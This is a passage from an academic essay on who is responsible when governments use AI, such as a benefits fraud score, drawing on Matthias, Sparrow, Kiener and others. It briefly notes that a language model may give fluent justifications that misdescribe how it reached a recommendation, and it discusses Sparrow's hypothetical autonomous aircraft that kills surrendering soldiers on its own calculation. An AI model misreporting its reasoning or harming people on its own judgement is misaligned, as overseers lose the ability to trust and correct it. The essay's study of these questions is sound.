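For the same reason, the argument proves less than its supporters may want. If a minister openly authorises the scoring system, publishes its error rates, explains what it measures and pays for a proper appeals service, voters can question her about the system and remove her because of it. It isn't obvious that legitimacy also requires an officer to read every file.

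Sometimes the person who answers for decisions has to be more senior than the officer handling individual cases. Engin and colleagues point out that a welfare system can make thousands of decisions that each look defensible and still systematically disadvantage one group. An officer working through single files would never see the pattern, and one family's appeal would not reveal it, so somebody has to monitor the results as a whole and have the power to correct them.

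### Treating citizens as agents

The remaining argument is about the people whom officials govern. Lucy, in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, contrasts two ways of slowing traffic. In the first, lawmakers set a speed limit, publicise the penalty for breaking it and leave drivers to decide what to do. Lawmakers who do this assume that drivers can understand a rule, think about it and change their conduct. This is also why laws have to be public, reasonably clear, possible to obey and not retrospective. Lucy notes that it would be silly to order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October, because trees cannot understand an order or act on it.

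The alternative is to build cars that cannot exceed the limit. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this "technological management". Lucy grants that it would save lives and spare the courts much work. But drivers would no longer need to know the limit or choose to respect it.

Lucy then imagines replacing most of private law in this way. Contracts would execute themselves, electronic fences would guard property, and infallible machines would drive and perform surgery. People would seem to have less agency, meaning less scope to act on their own understanding and plans. Lucy accepts that they could use their agency on better things than contracts, but doubts that they would, given how little respect the companies behind the technology have so far shown for their users' agency. Another reply is that the machines would gain the agency that people lost. Lucy concedes that such systems do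 have agency on a modest definition, but thinks we can still value people for their own sake and machines only for their uses.

The hardest objection is that much of what people would lose is the opportunity to break the law. Lucy answers that agency may be valuable even when someone uses it badly, but says little to defend this view. It is not a very persuasive argument against speed limiters, because most people would give up the freedom to speed if it meant fewer children were killed.

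Yeung's *Responsibility and AI* (2019), the final version of the Council of Europe study, offers a better reason to worry about the approach as a general way of governing. She argues that citizens form a moral community because they can wrong one another and hold one another to account. The rule of law ultimately rests on their mutual respect and self-restraint, which technological control cannot replace. The inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are orderly and apparently happy, but they show no self-restraint because their rulers have left them nothing to restrain. Yeung also warns that profiling people on a large scale may treat them as objects rather than moral subjects.

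A fraud score sorts claimants by how much they resemble people who lied on their forms. Unlike a speed limiter, it does not stop anyone from breaking the rules. A claimant can obey a rule to report new income within a month, but she cannot obey a score, because nobody has told her how to keep it low and it may rise because of what other people did. How serious this is depends on how the agency uses the score. If the agency uses it only to select files for a fair check, the published rules still determine who gets paid, and tax offices have long chosen whom to audit in similar ways. If a high score in practice ends the payments, the agency has replaced a rule the claimant could follow with a prediction about her.

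Lucy writes about law, but elections rest on the same assumption about citizens. If a model could predict every vote correctly, and the government used its predictions instead of holding an election, the same people would sit in parliament. But no voter could change their mind at the last minute, and the new members would owe their seats to a forecast, so the chain of delegation would no longer begin with a decision by the voters.

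### AI inside a human chain

Schmitz and Bryson believe governments can use AI extensively without breaking this chain. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if it hides a lack of responsibility by treating something unsuitable, such as software, as a moral agent. In their view, ethics sinks result from choices about how to design and buy systems, so governments can avoid them. They think AI systems should serve as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, increasing what it can do while voters, politicians and officials determine its direction.

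Their framework has three rules:

1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that involves AI.
2. Make sure that people can verify whether the systems work correctly.
3. Introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful carrying out of the law nor the state's long-term ability to serve the public, which they call stewardship.

The accountability rule requires every moral agent in the organisation to be human and ultimately answerable to elected officials. One of these people must also take responsibility for the work of suppliers and consultants. That person needs something to lose and must also have the freedom to decide, which operators in a moral crumple zone lack. The rule suits agencies better than courts, because a judge who had to answer to a minister for each sentence would not be independent. Judges mostly answer for their decisions through public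 hearings, written reasons and appeals.

Schmitz and Bryson think that, in a bureaucracy, people can always check a system's output without understanding its inner workings, as long as they can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. For example, if a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a person can compare the documents to see whether it is right.

The fraud score is harder to verify. The officer can compare the family's file with their score of 87, but she would have to investigate to find out whether they are cheating. The agency can verify the scores in bulk by investigating a random sample of flagged families and counting the mistakes. Schmitz and Bryson allow for verification "within some prespecified range of certainty", which the sample would provide. The head of the agency could then answer for the error rate, but the officer could not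 answer for the decision about this family unless she also had time to look into their case.

The rule about stewardship draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that civil servants with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. If an agency replaces many of them with one AI system, it loses this variety, and a government with extreme policies may meet less resistance. The state might also come to depend on a supplier that could go bankrupt or demand more.

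This rule is in tension with the one about accountability, since an official who resists an elected government is, in one sense, failing to answer to it. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge this trade-off but think that most public bodies fall short on both counts and can improve on one without getting worse on the other. AI might even help if the agency buying the system asks for the kind of record-keeping Bryson recommends.

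### Decisions that governments may not delegate

In a July 2026 paper, Engin and colleagues propose a firmer limit, a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that a human must make, however capable AI becomes. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or context-dependent moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The human must take part in making the decision itself, so supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough.

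In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue instead that someone must be able to bear responsibility for these decisions, and that better software does not provide such a person. They expect progress to make the problem worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for officials to second-guess it and the more pressure they face to defer. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which gradually removed human review of automated debt notices.

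They consider the objection that people write the rules for an automated system, so its decisions are really human decisions. They reply that core decisions are those for which prior rules are inadequate, and that writing a rule is not the same as deciding a case its author did not foresee. Another objection is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. They accept this, but say that these qualities improve the decisions without settling who answers for them.

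The reply about unforeseen cases works well for decisions such as whether a child is safe at home, but badly for parking fines. A fine is an exercise of coercive power, so it seems to fall within the core, yet the rule can settle almost every case in advance, and the council that made the rule can answer for it. Automated missile defence, one of Coeckelbergh's examples of systems too fast for human decisions, also falls within the core on a literal reading, because its results are irreversible.

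Engin and colleagues list welfare determinations among the typical members of the core, but leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. An agency that raises every pension by the rate of inflation is determining what people are entitled to, but no official needs to consider each increase. Software could also approve claims that plainly meet the rules, since a wrong approval would lose public money but would not take away a family's home. Stopping a family's only income is different, because it could lead to an eviction that may be impossible to undo, and because the evidence may need interpretation. The core would therefore be easier to defend if it were defined by how serious a mistake would be and how much judgement the decision needs, rather than including every use of coercive power.

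Even there, the limit has the same drawback as Susienka's right to a human decision. If the software makes fewer mistakes than officers do, some families will lose their income because an officer decided instead. Engin and colleagues themselves write that a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve results. They also reject human involvement that is only a formality, so the officer would have to read the file.

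### How governments already delegate

Bureaucracies had the problem of many hands long before they used AI, so it would be unfair to compare AI with an imaginary civil service in which every official answers fully for her own decisions. Schmitz and Bryson recall that the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In return, such an official bears little or no blame for the result, as long as she followed the rules. The political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge describe a "public service bargain", in which officials give up discretion and receive security and diffused responsibility.

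Institutions can also assign dispersed responsibility back to one person. A minister may accept responsibility for a decision she never saw, which Schmitz and Bryson call a "useful fiction". It is useful because she can order an inquiry, find out which rule or manager caused the trouble, and change the rule or replace the manager.

Legislatures also delegate to experts whose work they cannot fully check. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a model for AI in American administrative law. Federal agencies know more about their fields than Congress or the courts do, and their aims may drift from the purpose Congress created them for. Congress can still give them power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and it must be especially explicit on questions of major importance. Agencies generally have to announce proposed rules and consider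 public comments. They must also give their real reasons for what they did, not plausible ones they thought of later. A court can check all this even if it could not have made the technical decision itself.

Caputo suggests similar conditions for using AI to govern AI. With clear guidance, an AI system might work out when a developer should run a full risk evaluation, and an accountable human would accept or reject its proposal. For more important matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, humans might have to design the rules themselves or closely instruct and oversee the AI systems that do. This approach is more permissive than the non-delegable core because it requires more human direction for more important decisions, but not always a human decision-maker.

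Caputo does not discuss welfare benefits, but the conditions would suit the agency. Parliament would state the score's purpose, claimants could comment on the score before the agency adopted it, and the officer would have to consider the whole file. If she followed the score and someone wrote a plausible justification a week later, a tribunal could reject that justification.

The rule about real reasons is harder to apply to the AI system itself, because a language model can write a fluent justification that does not describe what produced its recommendation. Caputo hopes that studying how AI systems work internally and monitoring the reasoning they write out will eventually give people more insight into these systems than they have into human agencies. Meanwhile, American courts have become less willing to defer even to human experts. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no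 longer defer to an agency's interpretation of the statute that gives it its powers.

When a court rejects an agency's reasons, officials have to reconsider, and Congress can summon the agency's head to explain. If the reasons came from an AI system, the court would still need a person to send the decision back to. A legislature that delegated to AI on these terms would have to decide who that person is.

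## The case that AI can leave no one responsible

Some philosophers argue that although an institution can always name someone to answer for a decision, with certain AI systems there could be nobody who deserves the blame, because nobody knew enough or had enough control. They call this a responsibility gap when the resulting harm still seems to call for someone to be responsible.

### Machines that learn

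The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre. Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual tells users how a machine will react to what they do, and so transfers control, and responsibility for the results, from the maker to the user. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

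Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible for what happens. A technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover through a Martian sandstorm, with a radio delay of 20 minutes, may lose it in a hole through no fault of her own. Society treats such a loss as an accident and shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

Matthias then imagines a rover that learns. It records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and contained no mistakes, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument runs as follows:

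1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to be able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learns, which neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict.
3. So it is unfair to blame either of them for what the machine does as a result.
4. Society will keep using learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
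5. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

Much of the article defends the claim about prediction. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct each mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only test how it behaves. With reinforcement learning, a system may go on learning by trial and error while people are using it, so errors are part of how it works. The lifts in a 90-storey tower, for instance, could adapt to a week-long conference on one floor. If such a lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an expensive meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

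The fraud score in the benefits case may come from a model that stopped learning before the agency bought it. Nobody could interpret the model's weights, but the agency could measure its error rate and decide whether that rate is acceptable without knowing which family an error will harm. Matthias dismisses such statistics too quickly in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run well does not rule out an error in any one of them.

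Matthias argues that it is not always practical for a human expert to check everything a machine does. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available for every patient, nobody would need the system. Other systems work too fast for a person to follow. He concludes that morality and law must find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap, since people will not give up the machines. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a court can make a manufacturer pay without blaming it, so his argument works best as one about blame.

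### Autonomous weapons

The same reasoning, applied to war, leads the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) to a stricter conclusion in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

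The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Bryson rejects the comparison because designers choose much more about what they make than parents do about their children.

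The commander who sent the weapon looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for the people they kill. But a shell does not select its target. The more a weapon selects its own targets, the less the commander's order determines whom it kills, and Sparrow thinks that at some point blaming the commander becomes unfair.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a responsible agent must be open to punishment, and that punishment involves suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering called for the same sympathy as a person's, and the same remorse if the robot turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, so the army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

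Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot fully understand what is wrong with them. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. The dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and why they happened. The army could blame the commander anyway, but that would be unjust. He therefore concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons of this kind.

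Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The comparison with children suggests otherwise, since a commander who sends a ten-year-old into a village with a rifle is surely to blame for what follows, perhaps more than if he had sent an adult. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for sending the child and not for each killing. But if it is also wrong to send a weapon whose acts nobody can answer for, a commander who knowingly sends one is also to blame for sending it. Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 raised this problem, because they were still much like other long-range weapons that can go astray.

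### When a person still decides

Unlike Sparrow's commander, the benefits officer must approve the decision before the payments stop. Sparrow noticed that a version of the problem remains even when people make the final decision. A fighter pilot may see other aircraft as icons that an AI system has marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but has little time to check the marking, and Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking is wrong.

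Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that decision support can raise a problem even when the system has all its facts right. The problem concerns attributability, meaning whose decision it was. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter called Susan has one job to fill and many applications. If she read them all herself, her choice would reflect what she values in a candidate, such as team spirit or a good work ethic. Instead, she uses a program that ranks the candidates, and she cannot tell exactly how it weighs experience against education.

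If Susan follows the ranking, her decision depends on value judgements she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It exists even if she would have ranked the candidates the same way, because agreeing with the program's ranking by coincidence does not make its priorities hers.

In some systems, no particular person sets the priorities. Zeiser describes a neural network that uses doctors' past decisions to predict which treatment they would choose for a breast cancer patient. Physicians can treat the prediction as a recommendation, but it combines many people's views about which side effects are worth bearing, and none of those people was thinking about this patient.

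The fraud score would involve value judgements even without the recommendation beside it, though it might then look like a plain fact. Someone had to decide which records to use, what to count as fraud and how to balance missed fraud against false alarms. The designers of the lung cancer system accepted more false alarms so that it would be very unlikely to miss a cancer, which is reasonable for a disease that kills. A fraud score designed in the same way would miss few cheats but flag many honest families. An officer who thinks it worse to evict an honest family than to overpay a dishonest one would then be carrying out a policy she rejects, perhaps without knowing it.

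Zeiser suggests letting users inspect and endorse a system's values, or adjust them to match their own. Current tools for explaining AI systems only partly help with this. A heat map can show which part of a scan influenced a model, but a doctor still has to work out whether that part should have mattered.

For public officials, matching the system's values to the user's may be the wrong aim. Few people would want each officer to apply her own view of how bad fraud is, and Weber's ideal civil servant carries out orders she disagrees with. The values should instead come from the law, or from a minister who can defend them. Zeiser's argument shows only that the system's values may not be the officer's. They belong to no one if nobody above her chose them either, for example if a programmer accepted a default setting for the balance of errors and nobody at the agency asked about it. The agency's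 procedures may still name the officer as the decision-maker, which makes her formally responsible for reasons she can neither inspect nor contest.

### Many hands

The values in a score can go unexamined because so many people contribute to it. The classic account of this problem of many hands is Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about governments rather than computers. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that the people who know about a defect in an organisation may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. The harm may also be far greater than everyone's fair shares of blame combined.

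AI increases the number of people who contribute to a decision, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) explain in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Caseworkers who dealt with claimants in person used to have substantial discretion. Digital systems shift much of it to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who prepare the data, and the public seldom sees their work. Many of these people work for private companies that may not want to disclose how their systems operate. Public bodies also exchange far more data than they used to, so a mistake may result from several small contributions in different places.

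Suppose the family in the benefits case once received several months of unpaid wages in a single payment. The tax office's records show this as a rise in monthly income, so the family appears to have lied on its form. The people involved might then stand as follows:

| Who | What they knew and controlled | What they did not know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Kept the records and knew that they mixed single payments with regular wages | Did not know that anyone used the records to look for fraud |
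| Software company | Designed the model and knew that its overall error rate was low | Did not know about the mixed records and had no say in how the agency used the score |
| Head of the agency | Chose to use the score after seeing good test results | Did not know about this kind of error and relied on officers to catch mistakes |
| Manager | Set the six-minute limit after a trial in which it was enough for nearly every file | Did not know that files like this one take much longer |
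| Officer | Read what she could and approved the recommendation | Could not see what had raised the score or reach the relevant payslip in time |

Each of them could have prevented the harm, but each has a fairly good excuse. The tax office knew about the fault in the data but had no power over the score, and the head of the agency, who had that power, didn't know about the fault.

The excuses would be weaker if three other families had already complained about the same error, because whoever read their letters should have acted. Thompson would question the excuses even without those complaints. He thinks officials should anticipate common kinds of failure even if they cannot foresee the particular mistake, and misunderstanding another department's records is surely a common kind. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be hard to say who is responsible for the family's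 eviction, but easier to find out whose job it was to check what the income figures meant.

AI agents could make it harder to find the person responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes systems in which one agent coordinates several others. The coordinating agent is nominally in charge but sees little of the others' reasoning, and the others lack the wider context. If none of these agents can be morally responsible, none of them shares the blame, but they can still make it hard to tell which person's choice mattered. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent with no identifiable owner, which might trade shares through bank accounts it controls. A benefits agency that deploys an AI agent at least has a head who authorised its use.

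### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of the ways AI can weaken responsibility. They call it the culpability gap, which arises when AI makes outcomes so hard to predict and control that people who contribute to a harm have a legitimate excuse. They do not think it is entirely new, since bureaucracies and companies produced similar gaps before machines could learn. The worry is that people with such an excuse have less reason to take care, and that victims may be less likely to be compensated.

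A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their reasons to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient what supports it. The patient is left without an explanation even though the doctor may have done nothing wrong.

The public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain themselves to a forum such as a tribunal. It can exist even if somebody understands the system perfectly. A contractor's engineers might know exactly why the family received a score of 87, but if the contract requires them to keep the reason secret, the tribunal will not find out.

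The active responsibility gap concerns people's duty to prevent harm. They may not realise they have this duty, like a technology manager who believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern. Or they may know it but be unable or unwilling to fulfil it, like soldiers with too little training to use a new weapon lawfully. Unlike the other gaps, this one can give us someone to blame. If the manager should have known better, her neglect makes her culpable for harm that might otherwise have looked like nobody's fault.

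Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the responsibility gap as new and intractable. The label doesn't fit either very well, because Matthias asks society to find a solution and Sparrow proposes not using autonomous weapons.

Writers who disagree about the gap often have different kinds of responsibility in mind. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Sparrow is mainly concerned with who deserves punishment, and Maximilian Kiener with who has to explain and justify what happened. The officer might deserve no punishment and still owe the family an explanation, so Sparrow and Kiener could reach different conclusions about her without contradicting each other.

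Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the disagreement to the dispute Strawson began. Of the seven authors they examine, Sparrow and Heather Roff think people are responsible only if they meet conditions such as having control, and both find a gap. John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Johannes Himmelreich start from much the same view but think people can still meet the conditions. Danaher worries instead about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but find no suitable target. Coeckelbergh and Daniel Tigard start from the practice of holding one another responsible, and think AI complicates it without leaving a gap.

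Oimann and Tollon found nobody who started from the practice and believed in a gap. Seven authors are a small sample, and the method partly explains the result. Oimann and Tollon classified authors by their use of terms such as "control" and "autonomy", and someone who argues that nobody had control is bound to use such terms. Still, their survey shows why evidence about how people assign blame may not settle the dispute, since Sparrow can reply that the blame is unfair.

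### What the argument depends on

Matthias's conclusion follows only if control means being able to predict or direct the machine's specific behavior. A weaker condition would require only knowing what kind of harm the machine might do and being able to prevent it by not using the machine. The head of the agency had that much control over the score, and Himmelreich argues that commanders have it over the risks of autonomous weapons. Matthias takes his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, but a person can have what they call guidance control over her decision to switch on a machine even if she cannot predict what it will do next.

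The strong condition would also excuse too many people. A man who drops bricks from a roof onto a busy street at night cannot predict whom he will hit, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. A defender of Matthias could answer that the man had no good reason to take the risk, whereas the makers of a lift or a cancer test have one. That reply is sensible, but it means that the gap depends both on how unpredictable the machine is and on whether people were justified in building, buying and using it. If they were not, their responsibility for the harm may trace back to that choice, as the officer's would if she had skipped her training.

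This makes Matthias's claim that society cannot do without learning machines more important than it first appears. His examples include exploring planets, controlling traffic and diagnosing patients who have no specialist nearby. A benefits agency has alternatives, such as checking a random sample of files or hiring more officers. Saving money may justify using the score, but the agency cannot say that it had no choice.

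A culpability gap is therefore most likely where everyone has been careful. Even if the software company tested the model thoroughly, the agency checked what its data meant and the officer had time to read the file, a family might still lose its income through an error nobody could reasonably have caught. If they skipped these steps, there are people to blame, although it may take an inquiry to find them.

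## Replies: why someone is still responsible

The claim that AI leaves no responsibility gaps is hardest to defend in the case of the careful agency, where everyone takes proper care but the family still loses its income. Several philosophers think somebody is responsible even here, though they disagree about who and about what being responsible involves. Another doubts that it would matter much if nobody were responsible.

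### Choosing to take the risk

According to Himmelreich, the argument for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. A commander who decides whether to send a weapon controls whether anyone faces the danger, even if she cannot steer the weapon afterwards. He limits the claim to commanders who can choose between sending the weapon, which creates a risk of harm, and holding it back, which does not.

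A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion from the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk, was able to weigh it against her wish to drive, and chose to drive. The chapter treats owners of self-driving cars and commanders in the same way. They cannot predict which accident will happen, but they can foresee what kinds might, and they should know about these if they don't.

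By this reasoning, the responsible person in the benefits case is the head of the agency, not the officer, who never chose to use the score. Suppose the model flags 10,000 families a year, and tests show that one in a hundred of them will wrongly lose their payments even after an officer's review. The head then knows that the system will wrong about a hundred families a year, and those families can ask her why the savings were worth it.

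Whether she deserves blame is less clear. The driver seems blameworthy partly because we imagine her risk was unreasonable. If she had gone ten years without a seizure and her doctor had cleared her to drive, she would have had no more control during the crash, but few people would blame her. The head of a careful agency is more like the driver in this second case. The chapter defines a responsible person as a fitting candidate for praise or punishment, so its conclusion that anyone who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for the result is too strong. It also accepts that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

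In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that some harms caused by autonomous machines are blameless, so no blame is missing. For other harms, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real danger is a "control gap", which arises when a machine's level of risk is morally unacceptable. On this view, if it is unacceptable for the careful agency to wrong a hundred families a year, the agency was less careful than it looked.

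### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this "strict moral answerability" because she can be answerable without having done anything wrong.

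Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions, so the parents can demand an account from him. He may have little to tell them except that he took every care and it was not enough. Still, it would be callous to call the death bad luck and walk away. Kiener explains this with Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. For example, a parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, so he has reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents.

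Shoemaker disagrees with Kiener and holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement and gives him no reason to drive differently. Kiener admits that his argument is not a proof, and offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes the parents. It explains why the parents would have a complaint against the driver if he refused to speak to them, but not against a passer-by who stayed silent. This counts against the alternative view that the driver should merely show sympathy, which nobody has a right to demand.

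With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. Kiener imagines that Carol designs software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. How much each contributed to the crash may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first, but not whether they have to answer.

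The excuses in the benefits case may therefore protect people from blame without entitling them to stay silent. The head of the agency, the manager, the officer and the software company's staff all contributed to the decision, and their jobs included guarding against wrongful refusals. The tax office is a harder case because it did not know how others used its records. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using AI has a general obligation to guard against its usual harms, but this obligation probably does not extend to people who supplied data without knowing how it would be used.

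An abundance of responsibility is also a problem, because the family cannot question everyone who contributed, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out only some. Elish's work on moral crumple zones suggests that an institution left to itself may well pick the officer.

Sparrow could also object that he was looking for someone to put on trial, and that hearing explanations from blameless people does not provide one. Kiener replies that his critics must show why anyone would still need blame once people reliably answer for harm. Blame may still be appropriate if someone's answer reveals a fault. Kiener also expects that having to answer for harm will encourage people to take care, but this surely depends on what happens after a bad answer. It will change little if the head of the agency can give the same apology to another hundred families every year and keep her job.

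### Taking responsibility by saying so

Someone could make the choice easier by volunteering to take the blame. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, which a declaration cannot create. It is inappropriate to blame a commander who took proper care, even if she has agreed to it, and a careless commander is to blame whether or not she agreed.

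Kiener does think that people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, before or after the harm. Like a promise, the declaration gives someone else a claim. The victims are then entitled to an explanation, which they can demand or waive. Kiener first defended this idea on the assumption that responsibility gaps exist. In his work on abundance, he adds that the declaration need not create responsibility out of nothing. Many people are already answerable, and the one who steps forward lets the victims single her out without doing her an injustice.

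According to Kiener, only people involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility for what it does, since the victims might find it insulting if a stranger claimed to. Nobody can take on blame or punishment in this way. Because taking responsibility is voluntary, perhaps nobody will do it, so Kiener suggests making it a condition of some jobs. He also thinks it can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility.

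The head of the benefits agency could do this by signing every letter that stops a family's payments and agreeing to answer questions about it. But the agency could also add a box to the officer's screen that reads "I take responsibility for this decision", and make her tick it before she can open the next file. She would then be making the declaration without the freedom that makes it meaningful. A job that requires this declaration should also include some power over how the agency uses the system.

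### Those who stood to gain

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that when nobody seems to be responsible, responsibility should go primarily to people who meet two conditions. They intentionally and voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control", meaning that an earlier choice of theirs made the present situation uncontrolled. They also expected to benefit personally from that choice. Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

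The control condition resembles Himmelreich's argument, while the benefit condition helps choose among the many people Kiener counts as answerable. The owners of the software company meet both conditions well if they chose to sell a model whose individual results nobody could predict and expected a profit. The head of the agency fits less well because, although she chose to use the score, the savings go to the public budget and her salary stays the same. If a better chance of promotion counts as a personal benefit, nearly any ambitious official meets the benefit condition. If it doesn't, the person who made the decisive choice may not count as responsible.

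There may also be cases in which no one expected to gain. A volunteer, for example, might install a free cancer-screening system in a clinic that has no specialist. Expecting a profit is a good reason to make someone pay for the damage, and lawyers defend some forms of strict liability on similar grounds. But it is less clear why expecting a profit should make a careful person blameworthy.

### Whether a gap would be so bad

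In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges people who worry about such gaps. He defines a gap as a situation in which a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify or reduce the risks. If the vehicle injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame. She would also be to blame if she knew the risk was high or wanted to cause harm. So a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious.

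Königs therefore asks what conduct would be blameless with an autonomous system but blameworthy with an ordinary machine. Examples are hard to find. If an undetectable misprint in a paper file had cost the family its income, nobody would have been to blame either, and few people would have called it a responsibility gap. Matthias could reply that learning machines make such accidents more common because nobody can foresee in detail much of what they do. That may be true, but then AI makes a familiar problem more common rather than creating a new one.

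The other challenge is to explain why a gap would be bad. A common worry is that people whom nobody can blame will have less reason to prevent harm, but careless people still have that reason if they remain blameworthy, as Königs insists. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that it makes no sense to admit that a gap exists and remain untroubled, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection. He would deny that there are any gaps if a "gap" is by definition a problematic absence of responsibility, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what the word means.

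Champagne has a more substantial argument about incentives. He thinks a truly autonomous machine's decisions have no causal link to its makers, so nobody can foresee and limit what it does or trace a harm back to the makers' negligence. If such a robot spontaneously murdered people, he writes, it would make no difference whether Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney had built it. This is hard to believe of any trained machine. Champagne accepts that training gives a system tendencies, and developers can measure many of these before releasing it. Investigators can then look for negligence in the records of those tests rather than infer it from the accident.

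*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two further reasons not to worry. A programmer can often stop an error from recurring even when nobody is a candidate for punishment, and people can honour a victim without blaming anyone, as they do at a funeral. But somebody must have the job of noticing and correcting the error, which is itself a responsibility. And a funeral shows that the dead person mattered, not that anyone owed them better treatment. The agency owes the family its money and an account of what happened, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

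### Meaningful human control

It would be better to make sure that someone can answer for a system before it causes harm. Researchers who study meaningful human control have tried to state what this takes. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise and develop:

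- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

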